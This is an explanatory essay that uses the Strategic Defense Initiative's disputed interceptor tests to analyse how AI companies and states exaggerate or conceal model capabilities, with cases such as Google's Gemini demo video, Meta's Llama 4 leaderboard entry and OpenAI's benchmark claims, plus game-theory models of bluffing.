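# Exaggerated AI capabilities and the lessons of the Strategic Defense Initiative

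## The Strategic Defense Initiative's test claims and the question they raise for AI

The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) was a United States research programme into ways of destroying nuclear missiles in flight. President Ronald Reagan announced it on 23 March 1983, saying he wanted to make such missiles "impotent and obsolete", and it was soon nicknamed Star Wars. The programme never produced a working shield, but it led to a well-documented dispute over whether its officials had told the truth about their tests. Companies and governments that compete in artificial intelligence (AI) now make comparable claims about what their systems can do, and rivals, legislators and the public have to decide how much to believe. The SDI dispute is a useful comparison because government auditors eventually examined the test records and reported what had happened.

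### What SDI was for

In the early 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union each had thousands of nuclear warheads on long-range missiles. Neither could stop the other's missiles, and the expectation of a devastating reply did much to deter both from attacking. An American missile defense would have greatly reduced the Soviet Union's ability to threaten the United States without reducing the American threat to the Soviet Union. Even an imperfect defense mattered, because it might have stopped the few warheads that survived an American first strike, though it could not have stopped thousands arriving at once. Soviet planners also had to consider this early, since new missiles and countermeasures take years to build. If they believed that American interceptors worked, Soviet decisions could therefore change long before the United States deployed any.

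The United States spent $30.4 billion on SDI through fiscal year 1993, according to *Ballistic Missile Defense* (1993) by the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor at the time. About $7.9 billion went on sensors to find targets, $7.4 billion on interceptors that destroy a missile by hitting it, and $5.2 billion on directed-energy weapons such as lasers. SDI's managers never received their full request, and between 1985 and 1993 Congress appropriated on average 29 percent less than they asked for. GAO blamed the executive branch for planning projects around over-optimistic funding and schedules. In May 1993 Defense Secretary Les Aspin declared the Star Wars era over and renamed the organisation that ran the programme. By then, the technology for a national defence had still not been fully demonstrated.

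SDI's officials had to ask Congress for money every year, during what Physics Today describes as a vocal public debate over whether the idea was feasible. A visibly successful test was therefore very valuable to them.

### The Homing Overlay Experiment

The disputed test was part of the Homing Overlay Experiment, an Army project older than SDI. Earlier American interceptors carried nuclear warheads, which made up for poor aim. In the 1970s the Army began to study whether an interceptor could destroy an incoming missile just by colliding with it, an approach known as "hit-to-kill". The Homing Overlay Experiment was the first serious attempt to do this.

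The Eagle's *The Homing Overlay Experiment* (2007), an account by an Army historical office, describes how a test ran. A missile carrying a mock warhead took off from Vandenberg Air Force Base in California towards Kwajalein Atoll, some 4,500 miles away in the central Pacific. Radar at Kwajalein detected it, and about 20 minutes into the missile's flight the Army launched the interceptor. Once above the atmosphere, the interceptor's computer predicted where the target would be and pointed a cooled infrared sensor, which detects heat, there. The computer then assessed every object in view, selected one as the target and steered the interceptor towards it. Just before impact, the interceptor unfolded a net of spokes, roughly four metres across, to widen the area that could strike the target. The interceptor and target approached each other at more than six kilometres a second.

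That speed makes the collision destructive but also makes aiming very hard. The Congressional Research Service's *Kinetic Energy Kill for Ballistic Missile Defense* (2007) notes that a near miss by this kind of interceptor has the same effect as a wide one, because the warhead flies on undamaged.

The first three attempts missed. In *Chronology of hit-to-kill missile tests*, George Lewis of MIT (1997) attributes the 7 February 1983 miss to the sensor's cooling system, the 28 May miss to a failure in the guidance electronics, and the December miss to a software error that kept the computer from turning sensor data into steering commands. The fourth interceptor hit its target on 10 June 1984, in the last flight of the series. According to the Congressional Research Service, the new SDI programme took this one success as evidence that non-nuclear interceptors had promise.

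### The 1993 allegation

Nine years later the New York Times, citing four unnamed former Reagan administration officials, reported that the hit had been faked. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Congress, Soviets Fooled on ‘Star Wars,’ Paper Says*, the officials described a deception programme, approved by former defense secretary Caspar Weinberger, that was meant to feed the Soviet Union false information about SDI. The false information had also reached Congress. One military officer said the programme "wasn't designed to deceive Congress" but that people had used it improperly.

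*Star Wars 'fake' fooled the world* (Reeves, 1993) quotes a project scientist on the technical details. According to the scientist, after three failures the team feared losing hundreds of millions of dollars in funding from Congress, so it put a radio beacon on the target and a receiver on the interceptor. On this account, the interceptor followed the beacon's signal instead of finding the target with its infrared sensor.

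Weinberger called the story "a pile of nonsense", and Aspin ordered an investigation. Army officials denied rigging the test but conceded, according to Aviation Week (1993), that some of their actions could have been misconstrued. The Christian Science Monitor's *Hasty Judgment on Star Wars Test* presents the most detailed rebuttal, which came from former officials. Frank Gaffney, who had served in Reagan's Defense Department, said that the interceptor carried no receiver and that the beacon's signal was too weak, and of the wrong type, to guide it. Daniel Graham, a retired general and long-time advocate of missile defence, said that an interceptor built to follow infrared light would have needed a different guidance system to follow radio. That system would have had to work perfectly the first time, and many engineers at the contractor, Lockheed, would have had to join the fraud. Both men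 had a stake in the matter, but their argument rested on details of the hardware, which an auditor could check.

### What the auditors found

A July 1994 GAO report showed that the newspaper's sources were right that the Pentagon had planned a deception but wrong about the fourth test.

According to GAO's *Ballistic Missile Defense* (1994), the Defense Department had a plan to make near misses look like hits, in order to influence what the Soviet Union believed about American missile defences. The planners also hoped to affect arms control talks and Soviet military spending. *Star wars tests allegedly rigged to deceive soviets* (Stars and Stripes, 1994) reported that the target carried explosives with a sensor, so that it would blow up even if the interceptor only passed nearby. Lewis puts the charge on the interceptor, but GAO found the hardware on the target. The scheme needed an interceptor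 that at least came close, and the first two missed by too much to fool anyone. The department dropped the plan before the third test, and although some of the hardware stayed on the target, GAO found that it did not interfere with the interceptor. Nobody had told Congress about the plan or the remaining hardware.

Despite its name, the "Star Wars deception" predates SDI. The first of the two tests covered by the plan took place six weeks before Reagan's speech, so the Army was already prepared to stage a hit for Soviet observers. SDI later inherited both the experiment and the secret.

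GAO concluded from the test data that the interceptor did hit the target in June 1984, that the collision rather than an explosive charge destroyed the target, and that the infrared sensor guided the final approach. The target did carry a beacon, as the anonymous scientist had said, but it helped ground crews track the target for safety, and the interceptor had no receiver for it.

GAO did find that the Army had made the target easier to see. Lewis records that crews heated it to about 100 degrees Fahrenheit before launch, which made it appear brighter to an infrared sensor. Officials did not report this to Congress either. GAO still considered the step reasonable because engineers were unsure how well the sensor would perform, and it found that the Army and the Defense Department had not misrepresented the experiment's performance. Senator David Pryor, who had asked for the investigation,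 remained convinced that the enhancements were part of a pattern of deception.

Whether Pryor or GAO had the stronger case depends on what the test was supposed to show. If it was supposed to show that an infrared interceptor could steer itself into a warhead at all, warming the target was ordinary engineering caution, because a team that does not yet trust its sensor starts with an easier case. But *Ballistic Missile Defense*, the GAO report by Spencer, Walter and colleagues, describes the purpose as a collision with a target representative of Soviet warheads. A legislator who heard that the interceptor had hit its target would reasonably want to know whether a real Soviet warhead would have been as warm. The claim of a hit was true, but Congress still lacked a fact it needed to interpret it.

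People on both sides have since given incomplete accounts. *SDI* (1993), an article in *Arms Control Today*, treated the rigging as fact months before GAO had reported. The Army's history in *The Eagle* quotes GAO's investigators at length on the harmless beacon but omits both the deception plan and the heated target.

### Overstated results, 1990 to 1992

Later, less famous flights provide better evidence of exaggeration. GAO's *Some Claims Overstated for Early Flight Tests of Interceptors* (September 1992) reviewed seven interceptor tests that the SDI organisation had flown since 1990, five of which it had claimed as successes. GAO compared each test's goals with its results and found that officials had "inaccurately described some results of four of the seven tests", as quoted in Environment Hawaii's *STARS and SDI Programs Come In For Hits from GAO, Congressman* (1993). The newsletter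 adds that officials had lied to Congress in at least one case, but "lied" is the newsletter's word, not GAO's. Aviation Week (1992) reported that SDI officials disputed most of the findings.

Two flights from those years, which may or may not have been among GAO's four, show how a result can sound better than it was. In January 1991 an interceptor called ERIS, a successor to the Homing Overlay vehicle, destroyed a mock warhead flying between two balloon decoys. The *Directory of U.S. Military Rockets and Missiles* explains that engineers had programmed ERIS in advance to go for the object in the middle. The hit therefore showed that ERIS could steer accurately, but not that it could tell a warhead from decoys, which is one of the hardest problems in missile defence. Anyone who heard about the flight without knowing how ERIS was programmed might well have concluded that it had solved that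 problem.

The other flight, in February 1992, tested a small interceptor called LEAP. Officials said that hitting the target would only have been "extra credit". One stated aim was to pass within 400 metres of it. Lewis gives the closest approach as 418 metres, but the test was still counted as a success.

The scoring system made it easy to report success when an interceptor missed. Each flight had a list of primary and secondary objectives, such as collecting data or showing that components worked together, and a test could meet most of them without an intercept. The agency or service responsible decided for itself which objectives it had met. The Congressional Research Service counted three failures in four ERIS intercept attempts, yet officials concluded that the flights had achieved half of their objectives and that the concept held significant promise. That conclusion may have been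 fair to the engineers, who do learn from failed flights, but legislators could learn very little from it about whether the weapon worked.

SDI officials based some of their claims for Brilliant Pebbles, a proposed swarm of small orbiting interceptors, on computer simulations rather than flights. Environment Hawaii reports that GAO warned Congress that the simulations were immature, relied on many unproven assumptions and did not show that anyone could build the system.

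### Capability claims in AI

The competitors in AI are mostly companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot in China. Both governments treat the outcome as a matter of national power. The companies compete mainly over frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time. A capability claim is a statement about what such a model can do now.

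Many of these claims are scores on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. On a benchmark of 500 mathematics problems, for example, a model that solves 400 scores 80 percent. The score depends on how the company ran the test. Suppose a model has a 30 percent chance of solving a given problem on each independent try. If the company allows one try, the expected score on problems of that kind is 30 percent. If it allows ten and counts the problem as solved when any of them succeeds, the expected score rises to 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97 percent. Both figures are accurate, but a reader who sees the second without being told about the ten tries is in much the same position as a senator who did not know about the heated target.

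Companies publish scores in launch announcements and in technical documents, often called system cards, that accompany new models. Other claims reach the public through recorded demonstrations, interviews with executives, testimony to legislators and leaks about models still in development. The company making a claim has usually run the test itself, as the military services did with their interceptors. Outsiders can run their own tests once a model is on sale, but they must rely mostly on the company's account of any model it hasn't released.

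The SDI record raises several questions about claims of AI capabilities. One is when a claim becomes an exaggeration, since the Army's 1984 report of a hit was true but incomplete. Another is why developers might mislead. SDI's officials had a budget to defend and wanted to impress the Soviet Union, and AI companies and states have their own reasons to overstate what they have built, or sometimes to hide it. A third is how far a rival laboratory, a foreign government or a legislature should discount a claim. Soviet experts, many of them sceptical of SDI, had to judge a system they could not inspect, and members of Congress depended on briefings from the people asking for the money. A competitor that believes an exaggeration may speed up its own work, much as the deception's planners hoped to influence Soviet spending, or it may insist on inspections before it agrees to anything. The two cases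 may not be closely alike, since anyone with an internet connection can try many AI models, while outsiders could not test the interceptor at Kwajalein for themselves.

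## What counts as exaggerating a capability

A maker exaggerates a capability when its claims would lead a reasonable listener to believe that a system can do more than the maker's own evidence supports. Even a true statement can exaggerate. For example, the Army truthfully reported a hit in 1984 but left out that the target had been heated.

The standard depends on how a reasonable listener would understand a claim, because somebody will misread almost any claim. It also depends on what the maker has reason to believe, not what it sincerely believes, because otherwise a company could excuse itself by never looking at its own test records.

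### Five forms

Developers can mislead in this way by several routes, and one claim may combine them.

- A fabricated result is a report of something that never happened, such as a score on a test that nobody ran.
- A staged demonstration is a showing arranged to succeed under conditions the audience doesn't know about. The Pentagon's abandoned plan to blow up the target after a near miss would have produced one.
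- With undisclosed favourable test conditions, the test and the score are both real, but the test was easier than the audience assumes. The model may have had more computing time or more tries than usual, or the company may have tested a version that nobody else can use.
- In selective reporting, a developer runs many tests or tries many versions and publishes the best result, which the audience takes for a typical one.
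- A forecast presented as present ability describes what the maker expects a system to do later, in words or pictures which suggest that it does so now.

An outsider needs different evidence to detect each kind of exaggeration. Repeating a published test may expose a fabricated score or favorable test conditions, but it won't reveal how many other results the developer discarded.

### Errors, sales talk and other near neighbours

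Some misleading claims are honest errors. Epoch AI, a research institute, runs FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, an update of 12 June 2026 addressed errors in 42 percent of the problems. A company that had quoted an earlier score was repeating a faulty number but had no obvious reason to know it. It would no longer have that excuse if it kept quoting the old score after the correction.

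Ordinary salesmanship is too vague to create a definite belief. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which announces a model launched in September 2026, begins by calling the model the world's most intelligent. There is no agreed way to measure that, and most readers treat such phrases as advertising. They can also find contrary evidence later in the announcement, where Astra scores 61.2 on a composite index of model ability and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scores 65.7. A specific score is different because a customer or rival may act on it.

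Concealment has the opposite effect from exaggeration, since it leaves the audience underestimating a system or unaware that it exists. Threat inflation means overstating a rival's system rather than one's own.

### Google's Gemini video

Google introduced its Gemini models on 6 December 2023 with a video called "Hands-on with Gemini". In the video, a person draws, gestures and talks, and a synthetic voice replies almost at once. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, shared it as a way to see the model's capabilities "in action", according to Tom's Hardware's *Google admits the Gemini AI demo hands-on video was staged*.

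Google's team filmed the footage, gave Gemini still frames with typed prompts, and dubbed in the speech later, so no such conversation took place. *How it’s Made* (Chen, 2023), a post Google published the same day, gives many of the real prompts. In the video, a hand silently makes three gestures and Gemini identifies the game as rock, paper, scissors. In the real exchange, the team put all three pictures into one prompt and added "Hint: it's a game." Given only the picture of the fist, Gemini had described a person knocking on a wooden door. Gemini also appears in the video to follow a ball hidden under moving cups, but the team had first explained the cups' positions in writing and worked through two example swaps. Chen acknowledged that Gemini sometimes got this game wrong.

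TechCrunch called Google's Gemini video fake because it misled viewers about the model's speed, its accuracy and how people interacted with it. Sissie Hsiao, a Google vice-president, replied that the video was "completely real" apart from some shortening (Robison 2023, *Google VP Sissie Hsiao*). Hsiao was right that Gemini had produced the answers, but the video was impressive because it appeared to show a model following live sight and sound, which Google hadn't demonstrated. Oriol Vinyals, one of Gemini's leaders, later said the video illustrated what such experiences "could look like". The Decoder (2023) judged that Gemini had the underlying abilities, but not the real-time video and speech. The video was therefore a staged demonstration, and partly a forecast presented as a current ability.

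Google had disclosed some of this. *Google Unlists Gemini Video After NAD Inquiry* (Mon, 2024) reports that the video opened with the words "Sequences shortened throughout". The description linked to Chen's post, below a button marked "more". A viewer who read only the opening notice would have learned that Google had cut some waiting, but not that Gemini had received no video or speech.

The National Advertising Division, a self-regulatory body for American advertisers, opened an inquiry into the video. In September 2024 Google agreed to unlist it, which removed it from searches, and to show it only with the explanatory post. BBB National Programs' *Following National Advertising Division Inquiry, Google Voluntarily Unlists Video* (2024) reports that the division never ruled on the merits. Mon adds that the division was not concerned that people who saw the video alongside the post would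 be misled. That seems right under the definition used here too, because footage that exaggerates on its own can be a fair illustration when the explanation is next to it.

### Meta's Llama 4 entry

Chatbot Arena, also known as LMArena, is a website where visitors type a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns these votes into scores with a formula like the one used to rate chess players, so a model gains more by beating a strong opponent than a weak one. When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, a version of one of them, Maverick, ranked second on the site, according to *Llama’s Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*.

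Meta had entered a version tuned for conversation, not the one it released. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, and The Decoder (2025) noted that the tuned model gave longer, more heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta "should have made it clearer" that this was a customised model. The released version ranked around 32nd when LMArena tested it, according to Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

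Meta's launch message, quoted by Willison, did credit the score to "an experimental chat version", and the entry's name included the word "Experimental". But heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that Meta gave no notice that the results didn't apply to the model people could download, which anyone choosing a model would have needed to know. This is a fairly clear case of favourable test conditions with inadequate disclosure. Meta denied artificially boosting its scores, but *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later admitted the company had "fudged" the benchmark results.

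*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that LMArena made selective reporting possible by letting a few companies test unreleased models privately and publish only the scores they wanted. It identified 27 private Meta variants on the main leaderboard in the run-up to Llama 4, or 43 including those on a separate leaderboard for image tasks.

Testing many variants inflates the published score because every measured score is partly luck. Each score is *s* = *b* + *e*, where *b* is the model's true strength and *e* is a chance error that depends on which visitors happened to vote. The errors average out to zero over many models, but the highest of *N* scores probably has a positive error, so its expected value is higher than that of a single score even if all *N* models are identical. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest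 score among 27 identical models will be about 20 points too high on average.

Singh and colleagues tested this on the real leaderboard by entering two identical copies of one of their models. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the difference was unsurprising, but a company allowed to publish only the higher score would have gained several places by chance. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

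Singh and colleagues could not see the scores of Meta's private variants, so their study doesn't show how much Meta gained. Many of them disclosed that they worked at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard. Trying several versions is a normal part of building a model. If a company releases the version that scored best, some of that version's advantage may be real, and fresh votes on it alone would show how much. The practice becomes exaggeration when readers mistake the best of 27 scores for the result of one attempt. Singh and colleagues proposed that LMArena publish every score, including those of private variants, and limit how many variants a company can test at once, perhaps to three.

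### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

In December 2024 OpenAI demonstrated a model called o3 and announced that it had solved just over 25 percent of FrontierMath. Earlier models had solved less than 2 percent, according to Fortune (2025). On 18 April 2025 Epoch AI published its own result of about 10 percent for the version of o3 that OpenAI had since released, according to *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025).

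The simplest explanation is that these were different models. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that runs another benchmark, had tested o3 before its release. According to a TechCrunch report carried by BusinessGhana, the foundation said that the public o3 was a different model, tuned for use in products, and that every released version ran with less computing power than the one it had tested. An OpenAI employee also said that the company had optimised the released version for speed and practical use. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* describes a similar drop on ARC Prize's own tests.

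Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives other possible explanations for the drop. OpenAI may have let the model do more computing on each problem, or used a better harness, the software that connects a model to a test and gives it tools. The problem set had also changed, from 180 problems to 290. That change probably can't explain the whole drop. A quarter of 180 is 45 problems, and if all 180 were still in the larger set, those 45 alone would be more than 15 percent of it.

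An attentive listener could have worked out from what OpenAI disclosed that 25 percent was the best case. Its research chief, Mark Chen, attributed the score to "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning that the model did a lot of computing while answering. BusinessGhana adds that the results OpenAI published in December included a lower score, which matched what Epoch AI later measured.

The claim exaggerated the future product, at least for people who heard only the headline number, but there is no good evidence that it exaggerated what OpenAI had in December. A customer who expected to buy a model that could solve a quarter of FrontierMath would have been disappointed, but a rival laboratory that wanted to know what OpenAI could achieve internally, at whatever cost, got accurate information.

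Some people concluded more from o3's FrontierMath score than OpenAI had claimed. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* describes how its writer, a former International Mathematical Olympiad medallist, was "really freaked out" by the announcement. FrontierMath's lead mathematician expected o3 to win an olympiad gold medal easily. But o3-mini, a smaller model with a comparable FrontierMath score, then did poorly on the medallist's olympiad-style problems. The medallist mainly blamed the type of question, since FrontierMath requires a number or similar short answer and olympiads require proofs. It would be unfair to blame OpenAI for the inference that o3 would excel at olympiads, because its claim was about FrontierMath and the benchmark's own creators also misjudged what a high score meant.

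Another omission was OpenAI's access to the problems and solutions. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explained that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 of the problems, and had access to the solutions except for those to a set of 50 that Epoch AI was still finalising. When OpenAI announced o3, Epoch AI disclosed the partnership but not the access. The Decoder reported that the two had a verbal agreement that OpenAI wouldn't train its models on the material. Readers deserved to know about the access in December, whether or not it affected the score.

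Epoch AI has since handled the issue better. *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* lists what OpenAI could see and reports separate scores for the problems Epoch AI had held back. On the main set, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52 percent of the problems OpenAI could see and 42 percent of the others. On Tier 4, the hardest set, it solved 25 percent of the problems OpenAI could see and 55 percent of the others. If access had been inflating the scores, the model should have done better on the problems OpenAI could see in both sets.

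AI has now solved nearly all of the benchmark. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on the revised Tier 4, which has 43 problems, two of them public. That score corresponds to 40 of the 41 private problems. Forlini found that OpenAI's announcement changed the score it gave a rival model, Claude Fable 5.1, from 87.8 percent to 78 and then to 83, all within about a day. Those scores correspond to 36, 32 and 34 problems. OpenAI said that it was correcting its figures to give the best estimates of the available models, and that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points.

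### A true result without its conditions

Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 is harder to judge. This benchmark consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. OpenAI's announcement gives Astra's score as 99.9 percent in its opening paragraph. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* confirms that figure but also reports a score of 62.7 percent for the same model. ARC Prize got the lower score with its standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. It got the higher score with a harness suited to OpenAI's system, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. OpenAI says in a footnote that it used its own harness, with two settings changed "to better match real-world performance", but the footnote doesn't include the lower score.

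There is a good case that this isn't an exaggeration. An independent organisation measured the 99.9 percent, and OpenAI says it didn't design the settings for this test. A model that normally keeps its reasoning from one step to the next is arguably handicapped when it can't. Anyone who concludes that Astra can master these games is correct.

OpenAI's results table also lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, at 30.2 percent. A reader would naturally conclude that Astra leads by 70 points. If Opus 5 earned its score on the standard harness, the lead on that harness is only about 32 points. So the omission may well exaggerate Astra's lead, though not what Astra can do, and a competitor deciding how urgently to respond would care more about the lead. Google's launch of Gemini raised the same problem in 2023. *Google's Multimodal Challenger* noted that Google's headline score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice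 exam, came from a more generous prompting method than most published scores used, and that OpenAI's GPT-4 scored higher than Gemini under the usual one.

A workable rule is that a maker must disclose a condition if knowing it would change a reasonable reader's estimate of the ability. By that rule, the Army should have told Congress about the heated target.

Printing both scores together and saying which harness produced each would correct the ARC-AGI-3 claim, and ARC Prize has decided to do this on its leaderboard. For any benchmark score, readers need to know exactly which version of the model the company tested, whether the public can use that version, how many tries and how much computing power it had, and whether the developer had access to the questions. If the company picked the result from several runs or versions, it should say how many there were.

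A general disclaimer is a poor substitute for specific disclosure. OpenAI states at the foot of its tables that scores are "the maximum at any effort", meaning the best result across settings for how long the model reasons. With the harness suited to OpenAI's system, Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 ranged only from 96.7 to 99.9 percent across six such settings, so choosing the best hardly mattered. With the standard harness, they ranged from 17.5 to 62.7 percent. The same disclaimer would cover both cases, so a reader couldn't tell from it how much choosing the best setting had raised the score.

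OpenAI reported its cybersecurity results better. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI acknowledged that the model might have encountered older flaws in training, so it built a second test from flaws of the previous three months, on which Astra scored 39 percent. Both scores are in the same table, although the opening paragraph gives only the 100 percent. By contrast, Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Forlini that OpenAI's technical document on Astra didn't even give the number of items in its test for false statements.

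### Whether intent matters

The definition covers both deliberate and unintended exaggeration. A rival that believed Gemini could hold a live conversation about what it saw would have misjudged Google's position by the same amount whether Google set out to deceive or its video team got carried away. Intent does affect how far the rival should trust the next claim, since a company that misled people deliberately is more likely to do it again. Intent also distinguishes a bluff from other exaggerations, because a bluff is meant to change what a rival does.

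Blame for an exaggeration depends on intent as well as harm, and the two don't always go together. The Pentagon officials who planned to fake a hit meant to deceive but fooled nobody, while the engineers who heated the target may have misled Congress without meaning to. Most people would reasonably judge the officials more harshly. American law makes a similar distinction. Regulators can act against a misleading advertisement without proving that the advertiser meant to deceive, but a finding of securities fraud generally requires intent or recklessness.

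Intent is also much harder for outsiders to establish. LMArena's users could see within days that the released Llama 4 model ranked far below the version Meta had advertised, but not why Meta had entered a different version. The frankest account eventually came from LeCun, a former insider.

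## Why firms and states overstate their AI, and when they understate it

Outsiders can rarely prove that a developer meant to mislead them, but they can work out what it stood to gain, which depends on its audience. Investors, customers, recruits, legislators, allies and rivals react differently to the same claim about a system, and some of them cause problems for a developer that seems too strong.

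### What a developer gains from seeming strong

Investors in AI companies are mostly paying for profits that are years away, so the price depends on how powerful they expect the technology to become. Serazio (2026) argues in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* that the most valuable companies in history have to be selling the most powerful technologies in history. Customers who commit to a supplier for several years want one that will stay ahead, and many researchers want to work on the best models. AI companies are especially tempted to exaggerate to these groups because the money and talent they bring may help make the claims true.

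Legislators control budgets and rules. Government agencies with AI programmes have budgets to defend, as SDI's officials did. AI companies want public contracts, data centre permits and a say in how governments regulate them.

States also want to impress their allies. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, observes that people and societies side with likely winners, and borrows an example from the strategist Edward Luttwak. Soviet designers crowded missiles, guns and antennae onto their warships' decks, where everyone could see them. American designers put missiles in silos inside the hull, which was much better technology but made the ships look unimpressive.

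A rival that believes an exaggeration may waste money or give up. Mahnken writes in *Selective Disclosure* that states sometimes reveal a weapon so that competitors will spend money countering something they only partly understand. One of his case studies is the Homing Overlay Experiment.

*Strategically revealing capabilities in General Lotto games* (Paarporn and Brown, 2022) uses a mathematical model to study when it helps to signal one's capabilities. One player is either strong or weak, and only that player knows which. That player sends a signal to an opponent, who then decides how much to spend on competing. A strong player always signals strength, and a weak one may bluff by doing the same.

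A simplified example shows why a weak player should bluff only some of the time. Suppose a strong player always signals its strength, and a weak one can bluff by sending the same signal. The opponent starts out thinking there is a 30 percent chance that the player is strong, and will give up once that estimate reaches 60 percent. If weak players never bluff, the signal is always true, but the opponent gives up only 30 percent of the time. If they always bluff, the signal carries no information and the opponent never gives up. If they bluff two times in seven, a strong player sends the signal in 30 percent of all cases and a weak one in 20 percent (0.7 × 2/7). The signal is then true 60 percent of the times it is sent, which is just enough to make the opponent give up, so the opponent gives up in half of all cases.

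The best policy in Paarporn and Brown's model also maximises the chance that the opponent stays out, and under some conditions it nearly doubles the player's payoff. But they assume the opponent knows how often a weak player bluffs, which a real laboratory or government would have to guess.

### The basic condition

An exaggeration pays when

*p* × *G* > *q* × *L*

where *G* is the gain if the audience believes the claim, *p* is the chance that it does, *L* is the penalty if somebody exposes the claim, and *q* is the chance of that.

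Suppose a company would gain $100 million if investors believed an exaggerated claim. It estimates a 50 percent chance that they will believe the claim and a 30 percent chance that the exaggeration will be exposed. The expected gain is 0.5 × $100 million, or $50 million. To make the exaggeration unprofitable on average, the penalty for exposure would have to exceed $50 million divided by 0.3, or about $167 million. A penalty equal to the full $100 million gain would be too small.

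Better checking makes a false claim less likely to be believed and more likely to be exposed. If it cut the chance of belief to 20 percent and raised the chance of exposure to 60 percent, the break-even penalty would fall to about $33 million. The penalty can include fines for false claims, lost customers and the harm from having later claims doubted.

Limited assets and delay make exaggeration more attractive than this calculation suggests. A start-up worth $50 million can't lose $167 million, so a penalty of that size deters it no more than one of $50 million. The people who made a claim may also have sold their shares or changed jobs before anyone disproves it. GAO reported on the Pentagon's deception plan in 1994, ten years after the last Homing Overlay flight, so any penalty would have fallen largely on other people.

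A bigger exaggeration offers a bigger gain, but fewer people will believe it and more will try to disprove it. That may be why Google and Meta exaggerated real results rather than inventing them.

### Claims that reach several audiences

A public claim also reaches people who may react badly to it. Suppose that, if believed, the claim would win $100 million from investors but also lead to regulation costing the company $80 million. If the chance of being believed is still 50 percent, the expected gain drops from $50 million to $10 million. If a rival who believed the claim would also work harder, costing the company another $30 million, the company should expect to lose $5 million, even if nobody exposed the exaggeration. It might then do better to understate what its system can do.

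Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, worked out when listeners can believe a speaker in this position. In their model, the speaker knows which of two things is true, such as whether its AI model is strong or weak. It then makes a claim that nobody can check and that doesn't directly affect its payoff. Two listeners each choose an action, and the speaker's payoff is the sum of what it gets from both.

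Let *v* be what the speaker gains by telling one listener the truth instead of lying, and let *w* be what it gains by telling the other listener the truth. Both can be negative, and both may depend on whether the model is strong or weak. In private, the speaker is credible to a listener only if its gain from telling that listener the truth is at least zero in both cases. In public, it is credible only if *v* + *w* is at least zero in both cases.

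The following figures, in millions of dollars, are invented. The company always wants investors to think its model is strong and a regulator to think the model is weak.

| What the company gains by telling the truth | Model is strong | Model is weak |
|---|---|---|
| From investors (*v*) | +3 | −3 |
| From the regulator (*w*) | −2 | +4 |
| From both, in public (*v* + *w*) | +1 | +1 |

Investors and regulators can both trust what this company says publicly, though neither could trust what it told them privately. If its model were weak, boasting publicly would bring in $3 million from investors but cost $4 million in regulation. If its model were strong, playing it down would save $2 million in regulation but lose $3 million of investment. Farrell and Gibbons call this effect mutual discipline.

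The result holds only if regulation costs the company more when its model is weak, perhaps because it then has less revenue to pay for compliance. If regulation cost $2 million whether the model was strong or weak, a company with a weak model would gain by boasting in public too. A company may therefore exaggerate its AI even to an audience that dislikes powerful AI.

One audience can also ruin communication with another. In an example from Farrell and Gibbons, a firm has reasons to be honest with investors but always wants to scare potential competitors away from its market. Competitors can learn something from the firm's public statements if investors matter more to it, but if keeping competitors out matters more, even investors can't believe those statements.

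The Pentagon's deception plan carried a similar danger for Congress. The planners meant the fake hit to deceive Moscow, but Congress would also have heard about it when deciding on funding. Neither audience gave the planners a reason to be honest, because the Pentagon benefited if the Soviet Union feared the interceptor and if Congress paid for it. Officials could have deceived only Moscow by telling the relevant committees the truth in secret, but they told nobody in Congress.

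*Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, by Battaglini and Makarov, later supported the general idea with a laboratory experiment in which adding a second audience changed how senders and receivers communicated. Farrell and Gibbons had also proved that a speaker with reason to be honest with each listener in private has reason to be honest with both in public, but McLean's *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences* (2008) found exceptions when the speaker can be one of three types instead of two. Legislators may therefore learn more from a closed briefing than from a public hearing, even when the speaker would have reason to be honest with each audience alone.

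### Reasons to hide strength

A state has to reveal a weapon to impress an enemy with it, but doing so gives the enemy time to prepare. Green and Long, in *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020), studied this trade-off using American efforts to track Soviet submarines during the Cold War. They concluded that states are more likely to reveal a secret capability when they doubt that the enemy can counter it and when they have a substitute for it, since they would then lose less if the enemy did counter it.

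Holmes adds that a state can show what a weapon does while hiding how it works. Similarly, AI companies routinely publish a model's scores but keep its training methods private. They get credit for the result and make it harder to imitate.

Slantchev's *Feigning Weakness* (2010) shows that a strong state may pretend to be weak while bargaining because it hopes to surprise its opponent if war comes. A rival therefore can't safely treat silence as a sign of weakness. Paarporn and Brown, by contrast, assumed that no competitor would want to seem weaker than it was.

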